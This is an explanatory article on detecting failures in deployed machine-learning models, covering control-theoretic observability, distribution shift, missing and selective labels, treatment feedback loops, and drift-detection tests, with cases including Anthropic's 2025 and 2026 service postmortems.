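# Observing the state of deployed machine-learning models: when, how and why they fail

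## What does it mean to observe the state of a deployed model?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. A fraud detector, for example, takes the details of a card payment and returns a probability that the payment is fraudulent. A deployed model runs on live data as part of a larger system, in which databases supply its inputs, servers run it, and an application acts on its outputs. A fault in any of these, or a change in the world that the data come from, can make the outputs wrong. Observing the state of a deployed model means working out, from what engineers can measure while it runs, whether its outputs are still right and, if not, what has gone wrong.

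The usual signs of software trouble often don't appear when a model fails. A broken program tends to stop or return an error code, whereas a model with bad inputs usually keeps returning well-formed outputs at normal speed. Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a wrong output delivered without an error message or crash. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and describe systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse.

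Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning* describes a data table in Google Play that went six months without an update. When engineers refreshed it, the app install rate rose by 2%. A learning system adjusts to a stale input and decays gradually, so there may be no sudden drop to notice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a larger case involving the company's Claude language models. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Two other bugs, in the software that generates text, overlapped with it. One of these occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly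 because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed, but for weeks their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

### Kalman's test

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has an exact account of when outside measurements are enough. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 under the name observability. The state of a system at time t is a list x(t) of n numbers that together determine how it will behave from then on. For a linear system without inputs or noise, two equations describe everything:

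x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The matrix A advances the state by one step, and C maps the state to the sensor readings y(t). The problem is to find the starting state x(0) from A, C and the readings. The first reading is C x(0), the second is CA x(0), and the third is CA² x(0). The first n readings therefore give a set of linear equations in x(0), whose stacked coefficients form the observability matrix O = [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]. If O has rank n, meaning that it has n linearly independent rows, the equations have exactly one solution and the system is observable. If the rank is lower, some different starting states produce identical readings. Stanford's lecture notes *Observability and state estimation* show that readings after the first n add no information about x(0), because their coefficients are linear combinations of the rows of O.

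For example, the state of an object moving along a line at constant velocity consists of its position and velocity. With A = [[1,1],[0,1]], each step adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged.

If a sensor measures position, then C = [1,0] and CA = [1,1], so the observability matrix [[1,0],[1,1]] has rank 2. From readings of 3 and then 5, we can work out that the object started at position 3 with velocity 2. If the sensor measures velocity instead, then C = [0,1] and CA = [0,1], so the two rows are the same and the rank is 1. Two objects moving at velocity 2 then give the same readings (2, 2, 2, and so on), even if one starts at position 0 and the other at position 1,000. According to Stanford's notes, "no signal processing of any kind" can deduce the state of a system like this, so the engineer needs a different sensor, not a longer record or a better algorithm.

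The timing of measurements also affects what can be observed. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of an oscillator whose position is sampled at regular intervals. Position readings are normally enough to determine the velocity. But if the interval is an exact multiple of half the oscillator's period, every reading equals the first or its negative, so the velocity cannot be determined.

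When measurements are noisy, observability is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The Stanford notes describe tracking a particle in a plane with four noisy range sensors, and measure "how observable" the state is by the spread of the estimation error. If the system is stable, meaning that its motions die away, the estimate of its initial state keeps some error even after infinitely many noisy readings.

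Kalman (1963) concluded in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (able to be steered through the inputs). Gilbert (1963) described the rest as "dynamic modes of behavior which cannot be ascertained" from the available outputs.

### What carries over to machine learning

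The useful part of this theory for machine learning is its comparison of pairs of states, which does not depend on linearity. If two states of the world produce the same measurements but differ in the quantity somebody wants to know, no analysis of those measurements will recover that quantity.

Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, use an example that fits well. Their model predicts, from records of New York taxi rides, whether a rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Imagine two months with the same rides. In one, riders tip as they did when the model was trained; in the other, a recession has made them tip less. The inputs are the same in both months, and so are the predictions and the confidence attached to them. Only the accuracy differs. Until the tips themselves come in, an analyst is in the position of someone trying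 to locate an object from its velocity. (In its general form this is a theorem: without assumptions about what may have changed, unlabelled data can leave accuracy undetermined.)

Much else does not carry over from control theory. A control engineer usually gets the matrices A and C from physics. Nobody has equations for the habits of taxi riders, so analysts can't determine whether the state is observable by computing the rank of a matrix. They have to argue from assumptions about which changes are possible.

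In Kalman's problem, the machine's inner workings are hidden. An engineer who runs a neural network can print all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and every intermediate value it computes for a given input. By that standard, the model is fully observed. But whether an output is right also depends on the world outside the model, and the weights are identical in both of the taxi months. If certain internal patterns accompanied errors in the past, they may still provide statistical evidence about errors, but only as long as that association holds.

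### The parts of the state

For a deployed model, then, the state has to include more than the model: it is the set of facts that decide whether the outputs are right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, separate the technical system, which engineers manage, from the environment that generates its data. Dividing the technical side a little further gives five parts:

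- the data pipeline, which collects, joins and transforms raw records into the input values (features) that the model reads, and where Google's stale table sat;
- the model itself, meaning the learned function in a particular version;
- the serving software, which routes requests and runs the model's arithmetic on actual hardware, and where Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 arose;
- the application, which prepares requests and turns outputs into actions;
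- the environment, meaning the people and processes that produce both the inputs and the right answers.

Naveed and colleagues add a layer for agents, which are systems where a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps by calling software tools. An agent's planning, memory or choice of tools can go wrong even when its final answer looks fine. This layer belongs to the application in the five-part division.

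A second Anthropic incident shows why it helps to observe the parts of a deployed system separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's models. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The third told the model to be brief, which hurt the quality of the code. The inference layer was unaffected. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and a search for a single cause in the model would have found nothing.

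### Signals, and what they are for

An operator can record the inputs, outputs and response time of every request, and often a confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own output. An operator who holds the weights can also record internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network. In a system with several components, traces record the path that each request took through them. When a label is available, the operator can check the output directly against it. A label is the right answer for an input, such as whether a payment really was fraudulent. Using any other signal to judge whether an output is correct requires some assumption about how the two are related.

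Labels are also the hardest signal to get. They may arrive weeks late, require an expert's time, or never exist. A bank that blocks a payment, for example, does not find out what would have happened if it had let the payment through. Late labels can also mislead. Shankar and Parameswaran imagine a power cut in one neighbourhood that delays the data from its taxi meters, so that accuracy computed from the available labels describes only the rest of the city. Even signals that are easier to get can be unavailable. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read, and one of the bugs behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

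Three things are worth estimating: whether a particular decision is right, how often the model errs now, and what caused a change. An estimate of one may be nearly useless for another. Knowing that a fraud detector is 95% accurate doesn't show which payments it misclassified. A fault can also be serious for the people it affects but barely change the average. If the misrouting of August 2025 had raised the error rate on affected requests by ten percentage points (an invented figure), overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points, because 0.8% of requests were affected. Anthropic would have needed labels for about 560,000 requests to detect that drop at two standard errors from a known baseline accuracy of 90%.

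"Now" also needs a definition. If a model is right 90% of the time for a hundred days and 60% of the time on the next day, its cumulative accuracy is still 89.7%, assuming equal daily traffic. Accuracy over the last day, or the last thousand predictions, reacts much faster but is noisier.

Shankar and Parameswaran divide the engineer's work into detection, diagnosis and reaction. Detection means tracking the pipeline's overall performance in real time, using a measure such as accuracy, when labels are late or missing. Diagnosis means finding which components have errors at a given time, which requires logs of each component's inputs and outputs. The number of simultaneous faults that a set of tests can identify is called diagnosability. Reaction means working out which repairs would help. This is a separate problem because several components may be faulty at once, and fixing one may restore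 far more accuracy than fixing another. The scheme treats the pipeline as a whole, so it does not cover the decision to trust or withhold a single output.

### Monitoring and observability

A monitor is a procedure that turns runtime measurements into an estimate or an alarm. For example, a monitor might chart the share of payments flagged each hour and message an engineer when that share crosses a limit. Observability concerns what someone could infer from the measurements, whether or not a monitor exists.

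Software engineers use "observability" more loosely than control theorists do. Honeycomb (2017), a vendor of debugging tools, took the word from control theory and applied it to the problem of "unknown-unknowns", arguing that teams should record as much context as they can because nobody can predict which facts they will need to diagnose an unforeseen fault. Leest and colleagues describe everyday practice as capturing logs (records of events), metrics (numbers over time) and traces. Shankar and Parameswaran's ideal system would let engineers answer new questions from old records without collecting new data. For example, if fraud alerts fell last Tuesday, engineers could check whether they fell only for payments from one version of a phone app.

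Keeping broad records is a sensible goal, but they can still fail Kalman's condition, which requires the records to distinguish the states that matter. For example, a million velocity readings are rich telemetry but leave the position unknown.

### Shift, false alarms and missed failures

Source data are the data from before deployment, with labels. Target data are what the model meets in deployment, usually without them. Any difference between their statistical make-up is a distribution shift. Write X for the input and Y for the label. The joint distribution splits in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves:

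- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. On New Year's Eve more taxi rides cluster around Times Square, but the kind of ride that earns a high tip is what it always was.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In an outbreak more patients have flu, and flu produces the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) itself changes. In the recession the same rides earn smaller tips.

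Published definitions of these shifts conflict, as Shankar and Parameswaran remark (their own definition of concept shift also holds P(X) fixed), and real changes mix the types. Label shift in particular also changes the distribution of inputs and how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If the share of patients with flu rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that a patient with a fever has flu rises from about 8% to 69%, and the share of all patients with a fever rises from 11% to 26%. Someone who watches only the inputs would see more fevers but could not tell from that alone whether label shift or covariate shift was the cause.

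A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a failure, and the taxi model shows both. An alarm on changes in the inputs would go off on New Year's Eve, when the model may be working perfectly well, but not during the recession, when it is failing. Engineers usually call such changes data drift. Leest and colleagues likewise point out that neither the source nor the size of the drift shows whether anyone needs to intervene.

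Even a monitor that measures the right quantity involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. A monitor that runs every hour and raises a false alarm 1% of the time will produce about 88 false alarms a year. If the model fails twice a year and the monitor catches both failures, roughly one alarm in 45 is genuine, and engineers learn to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small or gradual failures, like the one that kept Google's table out of date for six months.

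## What can be known about errors when labels are missing?

The two taxi months had the same rides and the same predictions but different accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about this problem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the analyst knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source data, P_S(X,Y), and the exact distribution of inputs in the target data, P_T(X), which is more than any real analyst knows. Without further assumptions, a classifier's accuracy on the target data is identifiable (only one value fits what the analyst knows) if and only if these two distributions leave just one possibility for P_T(Y|X), the relation from input to label in the target. More unlabelled data would not help, because the analyst already knows both distributions exactly.

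Anyone who knows P_T(Y|X) can compute the error rate of any classifier by averaging over the target inputs, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that two relations both fit the known facts but disagree about the probability of Y = 1 for some inputs that occur. A classifier can predict 0 wherever the first relation makes Y = 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes Y = 1 less likely. This classifier errs more often if the first relation is true than if the second is. Both relations fit the known facts, so those facts can't determine its error rate.

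The proof uses a classifier chosen for the purpose, so it rules out only a procedure that works for any classifier under any shift. A particular model's accuracy may still be knowable, because two different relations between inputs and labels might give it the same accuracy. Garg and colleagues add that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor, since someone who knew P_T(Y|X) could predict the most likely label for each input.

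Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit also applies to the estimator they propose in the same paper, which uses the model's confidence.

### A two-value example

Suppose a clinical sign appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 30% of those without it. Half the source patients are sick, and the model predicts "sick" whenever the sign is present. It correctly classifies 90% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, so its source accuracy is 80%. In deployment, the sign appears in 36% of patients, down from 60% in the source data. How accurate is the model now?

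| | Sick, among patients with the sign | Sick, among patients without it | Sick overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 75% | 12.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Target, covariate shift | 75% | 12.5% | 35% | 83% |
| Target, label shift | 25% | 1.6% | 10% | 72% |
| Target, arbitrary concept shift | anything | anything | anything | 0% to 100% |

Both definite answers come from reweighting the source errors. In the source data, the model misclassifies healthy patients with the sign (15% of all patients) and sick patients without it (5%). Under covariate shift, we weight each source patient by P_T(x)/P_S(x), which is 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 with the sign and 0.64/0.40 = 1.6 without it. The error rate is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 17%.

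Under label shift, the weights are P_T(y)/P_S(y), so the analyst must first find the new prevalence q from the sign's frequency. Solving 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.36 gives q = 10%. Each sick source patient then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives an error rate of 0.15 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 28%.

So the same observation is consistent with the model having improved by three points or worsened by eight. The difference is even larger for a doctor, because three-quarters of the flagged patients are sick in one case and one-quarter in the other.

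Tasche (2023) argues in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that unlabelled data generally can't show which assumption is right, because different joint distributions can have the same distribution of target inputs. The data can sometimes rule out label shift. If the sign had appeared in 20% of patients, no prevalence would explain it under label shift, because even a wholly healthy population would show the sign 30% of the time. At 36%, both explanations remain possible. A broader assumption that includes both types of shift doesn't help either. Tasche examines one, factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the input multiplied by a function of the label, and finds that it does not determine the label frequencies unless the analyst adds further constraints.

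Analysts therefore often choose an assumption by thinking about causes. A fever is an effect of flu, so label shift is the natural model when flu becomes rarer. If the "sign" were a risk factor such as heavy smoking, covariate shift would be more plausible. Analysts can also assume less and accept a range of possible accuracies. If the share of patients who are sick has moved by at most five points from its source value, both among those with the sign and among those without it, accuracy must lie between 78% and 88%. But analysts have to justify the five-point limit with something other than the unlabelled data.

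### What labels would settle

If clinicians establish the true diagnosis of n randomly chosen target patients, the share that the model got right estimates its accuracy p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. The covariate-shift and label-shift answers are 11 points apart, so a margin of 5.5 points is enough to tell them apart. For p = 0.72, this requires

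n = 1.96² × 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.055² ≈ 256 labels.

That figure relies on the normal approximation and on a guess at p. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size, but it requires more labels: n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.055²), or 610. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A margin of one point would take about 7,700 by the normal approximation.

An analyst who is sure that one of the two shifts has occurred needs far fewer labels. Among patients with the sign, 75% are sick under covariate shift and 25% under label shift. If the analyst diagnoses eleven of these patients and concludes covariate shift when most are sick and label shift when most are not, the conclusion is wrong only 3.4% of the time. Eleven labels are enough because the analyst has already ruled out everything else, including concept shift, which the 256 random labels don't require.

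The labels need to be randomly sampled, arrive in time, and record what the model was predicting, but in practice each of these conditions can fail.

### Late and selective labels

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) outlines a yearly cycle for a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Doctors receive the scores in January, the outcome window runs from February to November, and engineers train a new model in December. A fault in January's scores could do harm for most of a year before anyone had a full set of labels. Partial labels would be misleading in the meantime, since in March, for example, the only patients with settled labels would be those already admitted. An admission is known on the day it happens, but nobody can be sure that a patient has avoided admission until the window closes.

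Selective labels exist only for cases that received a particular decision. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that a model's average loss over all applicants is then not identified without further assumptions. This is the same problem as before, with accepted and rejected cases in place of source and target. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the deployed model accepts only cases with one input value, all of which have the same label, so the resulting records contain nothing about any other cases.

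Missing labels can make a model's estimated performance too low or too high. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated clinics that obtain labels mainly for hard cases and clinics that obtain them mainly for easy ones. The model looked worse than it was in the first simulation and better in the second. Weighting the labelled cases recovered the true performance in both. For example, if clinicians test one in five patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts five times. This works when the chance of a test depends only on factors that the analyst has recorded. Lenders can instead use reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with a second model's estimates. It depends on those estimates being right for people whose outcomes nobody has observed.

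Clinicians usually have information that the model lacks, and Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show how badly this can mislead in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and predict which patients would need a blocked heart artery opened or bypassed. Only patients who undergo catheterization, an invasive test, can have this label. The models did well among those patients, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among untested patients, the AUROCs for serious cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

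Their explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have hidden disease. Doctors test 30 of these 50 because of their symptoms or blood results, and 19 of the other 950. So 61% of the tested patients have the disease, compared with 2% of the untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of disease.

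The comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no artery label, and the 30-day events used instead are only a proxy for missed disease. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models on separate diagnoses and judged them all by 30-day events in the same untested patients. Models of three kinds of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model of unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. This makes it hard to attribute the reversal to the proxy. In a simulation, weights based only on the model's input did not prevent the reversal, but adding the doctors' extra information to the weights did. A hospital that hasn't recorded that information can't compute those weights.

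Experts can also estimate the missing labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It computes the usual measures from the outcomes that are certain and from experts' guesses about what would have happened to the other patients. This brings in patients the evaluation would otherwise omit, but it treats fallible opinions as labels.

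### When the model's advice changes the outcome

Even when labels arrive on time for every patient, they may not show how often a model is wrong, because treatment can change the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 75 of whom would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 50 of the deteriorations. The records then show that only 25 of the flagged patients deteriorated, so the model seems to be wrong three times out of four. The records would be the same if the model really had become that inaccurate and the treatment had no effect.

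Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model and real patient data to simulate how acting on a model's alerts changes its measured performance. They changed the records as if doctors had acted on the alerts, and varied how often doctors did so and how often treatment worked. As both rose, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, though the model's predictions stayed the same. A hospital that mistook this drop for worse predictions might retrain or abandon the model, even though the drop came from successful treatment.

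The feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients above 10%. Patients below that threshold don't get it and die, so the prediction looks correct. When engineers retrain the model on these records, the predicted chance of survival falls to zero. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of these patients, but the data would never show it.

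The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output from randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. Randomisation removes the need to assume that the two groups are alike. But once doctors rely on a model, withholding it may put patients at risk, as Ansari and colleagues object. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss trials that randomise whole hospitals or units. These trials can take years, and the patients and treatments may change in that time.

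Without randomisation, a hospital could check the model using only patients who received no extra treatment, since nothing has altered their outcomes. Most of them had low predicted risks, so the model's overall accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone else. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) therefore check the outcomes at each level of predicted risk. For example, about 20% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% should deteriorate. Their monitor adds up the discrepancies patient by patient and raises an alarm when the running total passes a limit, a method called CUSUM.

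They show that the check is valid under either of two conditions. The first is conditional exchangeability: treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared alike without treatment. The second allows doctors to act on unrecorded information, as long as the resulting gap between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time at each level of risk. A constant gap cancels out when an analyst compares this month with a baseline.

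Neither condition guarantees quick detection. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, heavy trust in the model caused long delays when the change mostly affected high-risk patients, because doctors treated nearly all of them and so removed them from the data. If doctors changed their habits just as the risks changed, the monitor's power to detect the change dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely, but doctors who suspect that a model is failing have a good reason to change their habits.

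In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, where a high score may prompt a follow-up appointment. One of their methods weights each patient's outcome by the inverse of the chance that the patient would be treated as they were. If one high-risk patient in ten goes without a follow-up, that patient's outcome counts ten times. Besides exchangeability, this requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of each treatment. An accurate model tends to undermine positivity, since doctors who trust it may treat every high-risk patient.

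Another of their methods raises an alarm if predicted risks are more extreme than the true rates in any subgroup. It doesn't need weights or the positivity assumption, but it still needs exchangeability unless the hospital randomises treatment. In twelve simulated settings, it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that accounted for treatment. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because a small subgroup that the model never handled well can trigger one. A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect some changes but among the slowest to detect others.

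These monitors test whether performance has changed, without estimating how good the model now is. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction that does. Let D be the bad outcome, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of D that the model causes. The share of alerts that would have been right without the model's influence is

P(D|A) − CE / P(A).

Suppose that the hospital in the earlier example flags 20% of its patients, and 25% of those deteriorate. Treatments prompted by the model cut the overall rate of deterioration by 10 percentage points, so CE = −0.10. The corrected share is 0.25 + 0.10/0.20 = 75%, which matches the true figure.

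CE is hard to find because it requires an estimate of how well the treatment works that is not biased by unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients. No test on the hospital's own records can confirm that the estimate is free of this bias. The formula also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts. The method has so far been tested only in simulations, where the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

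*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues for monitoring changes in treatment policy and patients' outcomes first, and predictive performance second. This could reveal the harm in the ECMO example, which would look like a success if only accuracy were monitored. But these changes are a poor guide to whether the predictions are right. As Ansari and colleagues point out, outcomes may fail to improve because doctors ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer, and they may improve because of the season.

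## Have the inputs changed, and does the change matter?

Labels may be late, selective or missing, but the operator receives the inputs with every request. An obvious first check is therefore to compare recent inputs with those from before deployment, usually with a two-sample test. The test's null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and its statistic tends to be larger when they don't. The analyst chooses a significance level, such as 5%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds the threshold it would exceed that often if the null hypothesis were true.

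### How to compare two samples

The usual test for a single numerical feature, such as a taxi fare, is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For every value, it compares the share of source records at or below that value with the share of target records at or below it. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of source fares and 62% of target fares are $12 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, the distance is 0.12. With n records in each sample, a distance above roughly √(ln(2/α)/n) is significant at level α. At the 5% level, this threshold is 0.136 for 200 records per sample and 0.061 for 1,000, so a distance of 0.12 would be significant with 1,000 records but not with 200.

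Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. Suppose two features are each 0 half the time and 1 the other half. In the source data they are always equal, and in the target data they always differ. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so a KS test on each feature would find nothing.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With s and s′ for random source records and t and t′ for random target records,

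MMD² = E k(s,s′) + E k(t,t′) − 2 E k(s,t).

In the two-feature example with σ = 1, two source records are identical half the time (similarity 1) and differ in both features otherwise (similarity e⁻², or 0.14), so their average similarity is 0.57. The same holds for two target records. A source record and a target record always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. Identical distributions would give zero. The analyst pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split to find out how large a value chance could produce. The calculation uses every pair of records, so computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

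An analyst can also train a domain classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy of 53% is already significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Engineers can also examine the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, which gives them some idea of what has changed.

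Finally, the analyst can compare the deployed model's outputs on old and new data, with a KS test on each class probability or a chi-squared test on the counts of predicted classes. This reduces an image with thousands of pixels to a few numbers. The reduction does not hide label shift if the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible, because any change in the label frequencies then changes the frequencies of the predictions. Under other kinds of shift, the inputs may change while the outputs keep the same distribution.

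### How well the tests detect shift

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran the comparison that later work usually starts from. They altered the test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), in ten ways. Some alterations added noise or rotated the images, and one removed examples of a single class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the test.

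KS tests on the model's class probabilities did best overall. They detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The domain classifier, which needs data for its own training, detected only 21% with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. MMD did no better overall than separate KS tests corrected for the number of tests. The strength of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 images, tests on the model's outputs detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones.

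Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from one source, differed significantly. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the comparison of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In another case, the source and target photographs showed the same objects from different angles. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate.

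Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful from harmless shifts by labelling the records that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift may be harmful. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but somebody still has to supply them. Accuracy on the most unusual records is also a poor estimate of accuracy on the whole sample.

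### False alarms and trivial differences

An operator who tests 50 features every day at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% of days, if the tests are independent. Real features are usually correlated, so false alarms tend to fall on the same days. If the 50 features were copies of one another, only 5% of days would have false alarms, but all 50 tests would raise one on those days.

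The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.1% per feature, the chance of a false alarm on a given day stays below 5%, no matter how the features are correlated. That still allows about 18 false-alarm days a year. Dividing the level by 365 as well would bring the chance of any false alarm in the year down to 5%, but with 1,000 records in each sample it would raise the KS threshold from 0.061 to 0.116. The monitor would then miss many changes that it would catch at the lower threshold.

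With very large samples, trivial differences become statistically significant. With a million records in each window, a KS distance of about 0.002 is significant at the 5% level. Replacing 2,000 of the million taxi rides with longer ones could produce that distance. Even if the model had been right about all 2,000 old rides and was wrong about all the new ones, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. For a bell-shaped feature, moving the mean by 0.005 standard deviations produces the same distance. A stricter significance level barely helps, because a Bonferroni correction for 50 features tested on each of 365 days raises the threshold only to 0.004.

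Many companies instead use a fixed limit on the size of the change, which causes the opposite problem. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's reference values into bins, often ten with equal counts. It then adds up (a − e) ln(a/e) over the bins, where e is the bin's share of the reference records and a is its share of the current records. A common alarm limit is 0.2, regardless of sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset of personal incomes, drawing each day's records from the reference data so that every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12, and with 300 on none.

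Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and 50 records, the PSI of a feature that hasn't changed averages about 9/50 = 0.18, just under the limit, so some of the dataset's 14 features will probably exceed it by chance. Singh also compared KS and kernel tests, but those results deserve less weight because they are inconsistent. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction led to far fewer false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

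An operator has to decide how large a change must be to matter, and can't do that from the inputs alone. A feature the model ignores can change completely without affecting its predictions, while a small change in an important feature may move many cases across a decision threshold.

### Testing for harm without labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose basing alarms on harm, meaning a rise in the model's expected loss, rather than on the kind of shift. In one of their examples, two classes form well-separated clusters and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test on the inputs would detect this change, but a model that separates the clusters stays accurate.

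Without labels, the analyst can measure harm only under some assumption. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) assumes covariate shift and examines how firmly the training data determine the model's predictions on the new inputs. Its method, Detectron, trains extra models to fit the labelled training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the training data, an extra model can't disagree very often without also making mistakes on the training data. If it can disagree often without making those mistakes, the training data don't determine the correct predictions for the new inputs, and the deployed model may be wrong.

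For source records, the extra models use the ordinary training loss. For a new input x, on which the deployed model f predicts class f(x), Detectron uses

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log ŷ_c, summed over every class c except f(x),

where N is the number of classes and ŷ_c is the probability that the extra model gives to class c. This loss is lowest when the extra model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes that the deployed model did not choose. Ginsberg and colleagues multiply it by 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. By their counting argument, contradicting the deployed model on all of 20 new inputs is then worth 20/21 of one correct source record, so an extra model has no reason to sacrifice even one.

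The first extra model is trained to disagree with the deployed model on as many of the new inputs as possible. The next is trained to disagree on the inputs where the first still agreed, and so on for up to five models. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one extra model disagrees with the deployed one. To set the threshold, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times with unseen source inputs in place of the new ones, and uses the value that 95% of these runs fall below. A second version replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, a measure of how widely the models' averaged predictions are spread over the classes.

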